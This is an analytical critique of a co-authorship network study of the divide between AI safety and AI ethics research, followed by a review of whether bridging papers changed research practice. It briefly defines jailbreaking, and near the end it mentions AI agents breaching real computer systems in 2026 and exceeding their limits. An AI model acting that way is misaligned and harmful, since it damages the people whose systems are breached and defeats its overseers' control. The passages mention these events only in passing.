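Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of the links in the author network joined people in the same field. They describe these links as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field or the other. This can't be right if "exclusively focused" means that all of an author's keywords came from one field. Every paper in the study has at least one safety or ethics keyword, so if a safety author and an ethics author wrote a paper together, at least one of them would have a keyword from the other's field and would no longer count as exclusively focused. With only exclusively focused authors in the calculation, homophily would have been 100%, however often researchers from the two fields worked together.

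Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated mixed authors in the calculation, but their other percentages give some indication. They report that 73.5% of links involving a safety author were with another safety author, and 68.2% of links involving an ethics author were with another ethics author. If there were only two groups, there would be 2.77 links within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318) for every link between the fields. Then 4.92 of every 5.92 links would be within a field, or 83.1%, which matches the overall figure they report.

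They repeated the calculation after removing well-connected authors, and did the same for a network of papers. The two-group arithmetic reproduces all ten of their overall figures to within a tenth of a percentage point, so they very likely counted only two groups. The most plausible explanation is that they assigned each mixed author to one of the groups, perhaps based on which field supplied more of the author's keywords. Someone with six safety keywords and five ethics keywords would then be a safety author. If that person wrote with a safety specialist, the link would count as evidence of separation, even though one of the two worked on both subjects.

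The 83.1% also needs a baseline. Suppose that the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose their co-authors at random. Safety authors make up 55.1% of this group and ethics authors 44.9%. The probability that both people in a pair come from the same field is then:

0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.505

So about 51% of links would fall within a field by chance, assuming that every author has the same number of links, that choices are independent, and that the mixed authors can be left out. The first and third assumptions matter little. In the two-group calculation, safety authors had 55.3% of all link ends and ethics authors had 44.7%, which again gives about 51%.

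About 17% of links crossed between the fields, compared with about 49% expected from random pairing. This puts the network about two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

The assumption of independent choices is a bigger problem, because Roytburg and Miller used the same papers to draw the links and to label the authors. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper creates a link between them and pushes both towards the safety label. If everyone in the network had written just one paper, all co-authors of a paper would have the same label, and homophily would be close to 100% whatever the relations between the fields. Leaving out authors with one paper reduces this effect but does not remove it.

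A simple example gives some idea of its size. Suppose that everyone has written two papers, and that a coin toss decided the field of each paper. People with one paper in each field are put in a group by another coin toss. Now take two people who wrote one safety paper together. Each has a 75% chance of ending up as a safety author, because their other paper has a 50% chance of being about safety too, and if it isn't, the coin still favours safety half the time. The probability that they end up in the same group is:

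0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

In this example, 62.5% of links would fall within a field even though nobody preferred colleagues in their own field. The effect would be smaller for authors with long publication lists, so 62.5% is not an estimate for the real network. But the right baseline is probably still higher than 51%.

Roytburg and Miller tested their result against two null models. One shuffled the authors' labels and kept the network fixed, and the other rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of links. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model. But both models break the connection between an author's label and the papers behind it, so neither can correct for this problem. A better test would shuffle the papers' fields and then recompute the authors' labels. Since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, some real separation would very likely remain.

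Papers with long author lists may distort the figure further. A paper by two people creates one link, but a paper by 20 people creates 190. If each link counts equally, a few large teams at AI companies could influence the total more than dozens of essays by one or two philosophers. Roytburg and Miller also defined a weighted version of homophily, but its weights reflect how often two people wrote together, not the size of the team.

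They found less separation when they treated papers as the nodes of the network and linked papers that shared an author. Homophily was 71.2%, compared with about 52% expected by chance under the two-group calculation. Of the links involving a safety paper, 46.5% led to another safety paper and the rest led to an ethics paper. The safety literature was therefore not isolated, at least in the sense that many of its authors had also written on ethics.

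Roytburg and Miller concluded from the difference between the two networks that the researchers were more divided than their subjects, and that the barriers to collaboration were more social and institutional than intellectual. That may be true, but the two figures measure different things. A researcher who writes one paper on jailbreaking and another on gender bias links the two fields in the paper network without working with anyone from the other side. The paper network shows that individuals could work on both subjects, but it does not explain why more of them did not write together.

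### How far apart the two groups were

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between authors in "hops". Co-authors are one hop apart, and people who share a co-author but haven't written together are two hops apart. Five hops or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled.

They took this as confirmation of the schism, but the full results, which are in the preprint's appendix, are less clear.

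| Hops | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within three hops, authors from different fields were less likely to be connected than authors from the same field. Within five hops, a safety author and an ethics author were more likely to be connected than two ethics authors. The cross-field rate was still below the average of the two within-field rates, mainly because safety authors were so well connected to one another. By seven hops, the difference from that average was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent distance between the fields may be due to ethics authors having fewer connections to anyone.

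The chance figure of 21.5% is also puzzling. If labels move at random among a fixed set of authors, cross-field pairs should on average be connected as often as all pairs in that set. For 1,233 safety and 1,003 ethics authors, the rates in the table average 18.6%, and no plausible split between the two groups would raise this to 21.5%. Perhaps the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and therefore more co-authors. Measured against 18.6%, the gap falls from 4.6 percentage points to 1.7.

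Roytburg and Miller also measured distance in a way that treated people as closer the more papers they had written together. Paths between the fields were again somewhat longer than paths within them, though average lengths were similar. Safety and ethics authors were probably somewhat farther apart than authors within the same field, but this was much less striking than the tendency to choose co-authors from the same field.

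### Whether a few authors hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on "a handful" of people. They measured how many of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors went through the best-connected people in the network. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5% were on 88.1%.

In almost any network, though, a large share of the shortest paths goes through the people with the most connections. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels in the same network were shuffled at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. The real figures are higher by 5.1 and 1.7 percentage points. These differences are statistically significant, but nearly all of the concentration also appears with random labels.

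Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors and measured again. Once they had removed 100 people, the share of paths going through the top 1% fell to zero, and they concluded that contact between the fields was "tenuous". But it also fell to zero in both null models. One per cent of 4,564 is about 46 people, so by then they had probably removed everyone in the group they were measuring. (The share was still 13.2% after they had removed 50 people, which suggests that they ranked authors differently for the two steps.)

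A share of zero means that none of the remaining paths between safety and ethics authors went through that particular group, not that the fields had lost touch. With 100 people removed, the top 5% were still on 81.8% of those paths, so the fields were still connected.

The figures for the top 5% make a better test, because they do not drop to zero.

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
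|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

After Roytburg and Miller removed 200 people, the share fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 points in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 points in the one with rewired links. These figures contradict their claim that the real network lost its connections much faster than the null models did. Any fragility seems to come from the general shape of the co-authorship network, and there is no good evidence that the links between AI safety and AI ethics are especially fragile.

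When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily among the rest rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. The share of links between the fields therefore fell from about 17% to 9%, so the removed authors had more than their share of cross-field links. This fits with the large number of mixed authors among people with several papers. But 400 people are almost 9% of the network, which is more than a handful.

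Roytburg and Miller also made a mistake in the abstract, where they wrote that "just 5% of papers" were responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The actual figure, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. The mistake is still in the version published in July 2026, and readers have already repeated it. In the blog post *Closing the Gap*, bradleclerc cited the 5% of papers and added that without the top 1% of "bridge authors" the connectivity between the communities "drops to zero". Anyone who relied on that summary would think that all contact between AI safety and AI ethics depends on about 46 people.

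These problems affect what one might do about the divide. Roytburg and Miller recommended shared benchmarks that test a model for fairness and resistance to jailbreaking at the same time, and research that uses interpretability tools from AI safety in the audits that AI ethics calls for. They also wanted conferences to set up joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. The better evidence is that most authors choose co-authors from their own field, which makes these proposals more relevant than supporting a few individuals. That support would be the urgent task if those people really were irreplaceable in holding the fields together.

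### No measurement from before the bridging papers

Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, the year the last two bridging papers appeared, so the study has no earlier period for comparison. It therefore can't show whether the 83.1% of links that fell within a field was a decrease from earlier years, which would be a sign of progress, or an increase, which would mean the fields had moved apart.

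Measuring homophily before 2018 would have been difficult because FAccT and AIES did not exist yet. An analyst would have had to find earlier ethics papers in law journals, philosophy journals and general computing conferences, so a change in homophily could have come from the change in sources.

The study doesn't show a trend after 2020 either, because Roytburg and Miller put all six years into one network. The number of papers per year in their collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. It includes 1,275 from 2025, but the proceedings of two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available for that year. Two-thirds of the papers date from 2023 or later, so the 83.1% mostly reflects research after ChatGPT came out, when many people who had never taken part in the earlier dispute began to publish on language models.

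Roytburg and Miller could have used the same data to calculate homophily for each year, or for the periods before and after 2023. The early networks would have been small, and people with a single paper in a short period would have dropped out. Even a rough series would still have shown whether cross-field work was becoming more or less common, though not why. Their preprint cites none of the bridging papers, and they were not trying to test those papers' influence.

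The conferences chosen also leave out most of the places where the bridging papers circulated. Of the four, only Prunkl and Whittlestone's AIES paper could be in the data. The data exclude the journals that published the other three, as well as *AI and Ethics*, the forums and the institute reports. If two policy researchers read Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, started working together across the divide and published in a journal, they would not appear in the network.

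### A map of 200 safety papers

In 2026, social science PhD students took a different approach to mapping the AI safety field. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, using reading lists, forum posts and searches for prominent researchers, and mapped co-authorship among the papers' 1,815 authors. They aimed to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They posted the map as a draft and asked readers what was missing.

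More than 95% of the authors belonged to one connected network. People with several affiliations made up less than 10% of authors, but more than 60% of the quarter of authors who were most often on the shortest paths between others. Most of these people had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Universities were the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced many papers but wrote more of them internally. A small number of people therefore also connect the different parts of AI safety itself, which is another reason to doubt that the concentrated paths Roytburg and Miller found are peculiar to the border with AI ethics.

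The students did not measure links to AI ethics. They were considering a comparison with another area, and mentioned AI capabilities research and blockchain system design as candidates. Their selection of 200 papers would not suit a study of the divide, because it was drawn from safety reading lists. Such lists will contain few papers that safety researchers regard as outside their field, and they are likely to regard cross-field papers that way. One reader replied that the publication lists of research fellowships and similar organisations would add several hundred papers, many of them not among the 200.

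The map improves on Roytburg and Miller's in one respect. The students gave each link less weight the more authors a paper had, so that large teams would not dominate the network.

When a reader suggested adding citations, the researchers explained why they had decided against it. They could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field with many posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much harder to interpret than joint papers, and they were more interested in collaboration than in influence. Roytburg and Miller had given similar reasons, which make sense for a study of who works with whom.

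## 2020–2026: Whether research practice changed, and why

Research practice changed somewhat after 2020, but there is little evidence that the bridging papers caused the change. The signs of change are clearer in the problems researchers chose and the words they used than in their choice of co-authors or venues. Some safety researchers began to study the social setting of AI systems, and some ethics researchers began to study attacks on language models. Nobody seems to have measured whether collaboration between the fields rose or fell.

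### Problems and vocabulary

AI Now, an institute that Prunkl and Whittlestone described as clearly focused on present systems, produced an early attempt to join the two concerns. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) took three of the problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and looked for real cases of each. Their paper went online in January 2024, but its newest references are from early 2020, so they probably wrote it around the time Prunkl and Whittlestone presented theirs.

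One of the three problems was how to stop a system from trying dangerous actions while it learns. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was distracted by a phone. Uber's managers could check how operators behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety research had to consider organisations, power and the people affected, as well as faulty designs.

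Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. Most safety evaluations measured what a model could do. The paper added two layers, one for how people interact with the model and one for its effects on wider systems. For example, a medical chatbot might pass an exam but still do harm if patients misunderstood its advice or hospitals used it to replace staff.

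*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) brought a safety concern to FAccT. It described four characteristics that give a system more agency: reaching a goal without being told how, acting without a human in between, behaving as if pursuing a measurable objective, and planning far ahead. For a literature review, a search engine leaves its user to choose and read the papers, while a more agentic system can produce the review from the topic alone.

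Safety researchers had worried about agentic systems for years. Chan and colleagues connected these systems with subjects familiar at FAccT, including concentrated power and delayed harm to marginalised people. They also insisted that a system's agency does not relieve its developers of responsibility, which answered an objection that an ethics audience was likely to raise.

The wider literature changed less than these examples suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, and that ethics conferences now publish work on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions). But when they labelled the risks in about 1,770 ethics papers, they applied "jailbreaking and cyberattacks" to seven papers and "bias in automated decision-making" to 843. About 95% of papers across both fields did not engage with the other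 field's positions. Among those that did, the most direct engagement was over whose values a system should follow. None of the 59 papers they classed as bridging the fields dealt with technical robustness.

Some of the overlap is also older than three of the four bridging papers. AIES, an ethics conference, published a paper on a safety problem at its first meeting in 2018. The paper was about designing less greedy reinforcement learning agents, which are systems that learn by trial and reward.

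The language of AI safety and AI ethics may have converged too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that titles and abstracts in the two fields grew more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers, though they caution that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent trend. The word "sociotechnical", traditionally associated with AI ethics, now appears in the titles of safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category in their comparison because it was unclear what the term meant in practice, so they may have missed part of the change.

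Researchers still use the old labels, however. Sætra and Danaher put "short- vs. long-term" in the title of their 2023 article, and in 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still described the divide as often reflecting a tension between present harms and long-term risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone's request for more precise terms seems to have had little effect on how people describe the dispute.

### Collaborators and venues

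Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship figures don't show a trend, but individual cases show that joint work was possible. *Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models*, from December 2021, has 23 authors, including Abeba Birhane, whose later study of FAccT and AIES warned against speculation about superintelligence, and Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier proposed making AI systems safer by having them debate each other.

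Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote that paper's finding that methods for reducing toxic speech in a language model can also bias it against marginalised groups, so a safeguard against one harm may cause another. Neither field could easily deal with this problem alone, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two study such conflicts together.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also had contributors from both fields, including Raji, Hoda Heidari (who co-wrote *Four Years of FAccT*) and the safety researcher Stuart Russell. But Roytburg and Miller complain that it concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness, so a mixed list of contributors is weak evidence of a shared agenda. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the report from the perspective of system safety, an engineering tradition that looks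 for the causes of accidents in organisations as well as machines.

Safety work appeared at an ethics conference again in 2024, when FAccT's proceedings included a paper on making AI agents more visible to outsiders. Chan and David Krueger, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, were among its authors. Krueger had collected safety researchers' reasons for avoiding machine-learning venues, so he probably had his own motives for publishing beyond the safety community. Movement of ethics researchers into safety venues is harder to detect because they had no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety.

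### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) gives both fields a shared venue. Roytburg and Miller write that its mission explicitly combines safety, ethics and alignment, and they call it an "inaugural act of unification". The association holds a conference and publishes the proceedings. The second volume, in which Roytburg and Miller's study appeared in July 2026, has at least 663 pages, so the association already attracts a lot of research.

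Yet IASEAI's call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who count IASEAI as a bridging effort, warn that fields can share a conference while their panels stay separate. Separate tracks help with reviewing, since a specialist in fairness metrics may be a poor judge of a proof about agents. But if researchers submit to their own track, are reviewed by their own colleagues and attend their own sessions, the association will have changed where they publish without changing much about how they work.

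IASEAI resembles the kind of conference Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted, where people could debate the assumptions behind different priorities. Neither study connects IASEAI's founding with their paper or any other bridging paper. The resemblance could easily be a coincidence, because anyone who noticed two separate research communities might think of holding a joint conference.

### Whether later work cites the bridging papers

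The bridging papers are mostly missing from the reference lists of later attempts to join the two concerns, where one would expect to find them if they had shaped that work. Raji and Dobbe cite none of the four, though only the two earlier ones were available if they wrote in early 2020. Chan and colleagues cite none where they introduce their subject and define agency. Roytburg and Miller also cite none, and this is stronger evidence because the divide is their whole subject.

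Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Prunkl and Whittlestone, which brings the number of identified works that cite a bridging paper to fourteen. But the paper was already in their data because AIES had published it, and they quote it in an appendix as an example of the papers they classed as bridging the fields. They do not use its four dimensions. When they call for frameworks that connect present bias with future loss of control, they point to an article that Kasirzadeh published in 2025 as "early work", although Prunkl and Whittlestone had proposed a way to compare such problems five years earlier.

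The missing citations show that the bridging papers had not become standard references, even among people studying the same divide. They are much weaker evidence that nobody used the ideas, since a paper's wording can spread without credit. In the same appendix, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Prunkl and Whittlestone's reference to "two seemingly separate communities". The phrase came from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not cite.

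Bridging authors' ideas could also spread through their later work. Roytburg and Miller draw on two such articles to describe the dispute. They cite a 2025 article that Prunkl co-wrote on arguments against AI existential risk for the complaint that safety research distracts from present harms, and another that Cave co-wrote on the difficulty of putting responsible AI into practice for the complaint that ethics recommendations are hard to implement.

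Researchers could also have got the idea of common ground from older sources. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites a 2015 blog essay by Jacob Steinhardt, one of its authors, on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety. The essay appeared two years before Baum's first bridging paper went online. System safety is another possible source, since both Dobbe and Weidinger and colleagues draw on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), cites Raji and Dobbe, so a reader could find work on joining the fields without reading a bridging paper.

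### What the bridging authors did next

In their later work, the bridging authors cover both fields but rarely argue for joining them. Prunkl's 2025 article is about existential risk, and Cave's is about responsible AI. Baum later published on corporate governance. ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote a 2023 proposal for certifying countries' oversight of civilian AI and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which has 38 authors.

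At least four of those 38, including Chan and Krueger, had also co-written the 2023 FAccT paper on agentic systems. Another of its authors, John Burden, worked at CSER, ÓhÉigeartaigh's institute, and 14 of the 22 were at Cambridge. They could have heard the case for common ground in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* from colleagues and not cited it. However, Krueger's interest in reaching other researchers would explain the FAccT paper just as well.

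Whittlestone's research combined near-term and long-term concerns before her bridging paper with Prunkl appeared. In 2019 she and Aviv Ovadya wrote about how openly researchers should publish AI work that others might misuse. They weighed malicious use, a common safety concern, against the concentration of power, which worries many ethics researchers. The bridging paper may therefore have described a practice she already followed, so her own research is poor evidence of what the paper changed.

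Cambridge's joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility, has a long-term aim, so it joined two institutions more clearly than it joined two fields.

People who made similar appeals elsewhere are a better example of argument turning into practice. Krakovna, who in 2018 called the two groups "natural allies", co-wrote a 2025 research agenda for sociotechnical approaches to AI safety. Its 14 authors also include Ovadya, Krueger and Luke Thorburn, a co-author of *Views on AI aren't binary*. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the agenda among recent calls to make safety research more sociotechnical. Some advocates of common ground therefore later planned research together, though they may not have needed anyone else's paper to persuade them.

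### Other explanations for the changes

Large language models are the most convincing alternative explanation. When ethics researchers studied court software and safety researchers studied game-playing agents, they had few systems in common. A language model can produce insults about a minority group, leak private data and help someone plan an attack, so researchers with very different concerns now test the same models. They also use related methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields try to learn human preferences and build them into AI systems.

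The timing also fits, since Roytburg and Miller describe research after 2020 as centred on language models. But language models can't explain everything, because Raji and Dobbe made the connection before ChatGPT existed, in writing about self-driving cars, film recommendations and a cancer-treatment tool.

Funding could have brought the fields together or kept them apart. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide partly to separate funding streams, conferences and university departments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether industry, philanthropic or state funding encourages confrontation between the fields. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported Kasirzadeh's part of their study, and the Long-Term Future Fund had paid for Whittlestone's research in 2019. Some funders are clearly willing to support work on common ground. A researcher might take such a grant because of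 the money, because of a bridging paper or because the subject already interested them, and the resulting publication would look the same in each case.

Government institutes may also have increased collaboration between the two fields. A public body answers both to people AI harms now and to people who fear what it may do later, so it has reason to hire from both fields. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat the UK AI Security Institute as a source of safety papers, and neither they nor Roytburg and Miller measured whether government institutes had this effect. An institute could just as well strengthen only one field by giving it jobs and access to ministers.

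In 2026 AI agents breached real computer systems, which made loss of control a present concern. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher can now study the same event, one asking who should compensate the victims and the other asking why the agents exceeded their limits. The old division of labour, in which one field studied existing harms and the other studied uncontrolled AI, no longer fits such cases. Chan and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the ethics community should prepare for systems that act without a human in between.

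These breaches may do more to bring the fields together than any paper on terminology, but they came too late to explain the changes described here. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, and Roytburg and Miller's data also end that year. If joint work increases from 2026, the breaches will be a more obvious cause than four papers from 2018 to 2020.

### What a before-and-after comparison would need

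A fair comparison would have to start several years before 2018, cover journals, workshops and preprints as well as conferences, and define each field the same way throughout. It would also have to classify authors by their training, earlier publications or other evidence outside the papers it analyses, to avoid the circular labelling in Roytburg and Miller's study.

Yearly figures would be essential to tell whether research practice changed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh published their labelled data, so anyone could sort by date the 59 papers they classed as bridging the fields. But even if all 59 appeared between 2018 and mid-2025, that is only about eight a year, and an increase from six to ten could easily be chance.

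To separate the effect of the bridging papers from that of language models, an analyst could look at subjects where language models matter less, such as self-driving cars. If safety and ethics researchers also began to work together on those subjects soon after 2020, language models would be a less likely cause. The analyst would still need to compare people who had read a bridging paper with similar people who had not. Readers were probably already more interested in common ground, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Data on who attended AIES in February 2020 might help correct for this, because people went for many reasons besides hearing Prunkl and Whittlestone.

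Even a well-designed study might find no effect, because any effect was probably small. If each of the 28 works citing Baum's 2018 paper in Crossref had led to one additional paper combining safety and ethics, those 28 papers would equal less than 5% of the 609 mixed papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, and ordinary growth in AI research would hide them. Interviews would be more likely to detect an influence of this size. The first interviews should be with people who took safety work to FAccT, wrote the 2025 sociotechnical agenda or founded IASEAI. They could say whether they had read a bridging paper and what they were already planning when they read it. Dated drafts or grant applications could help check their memories.
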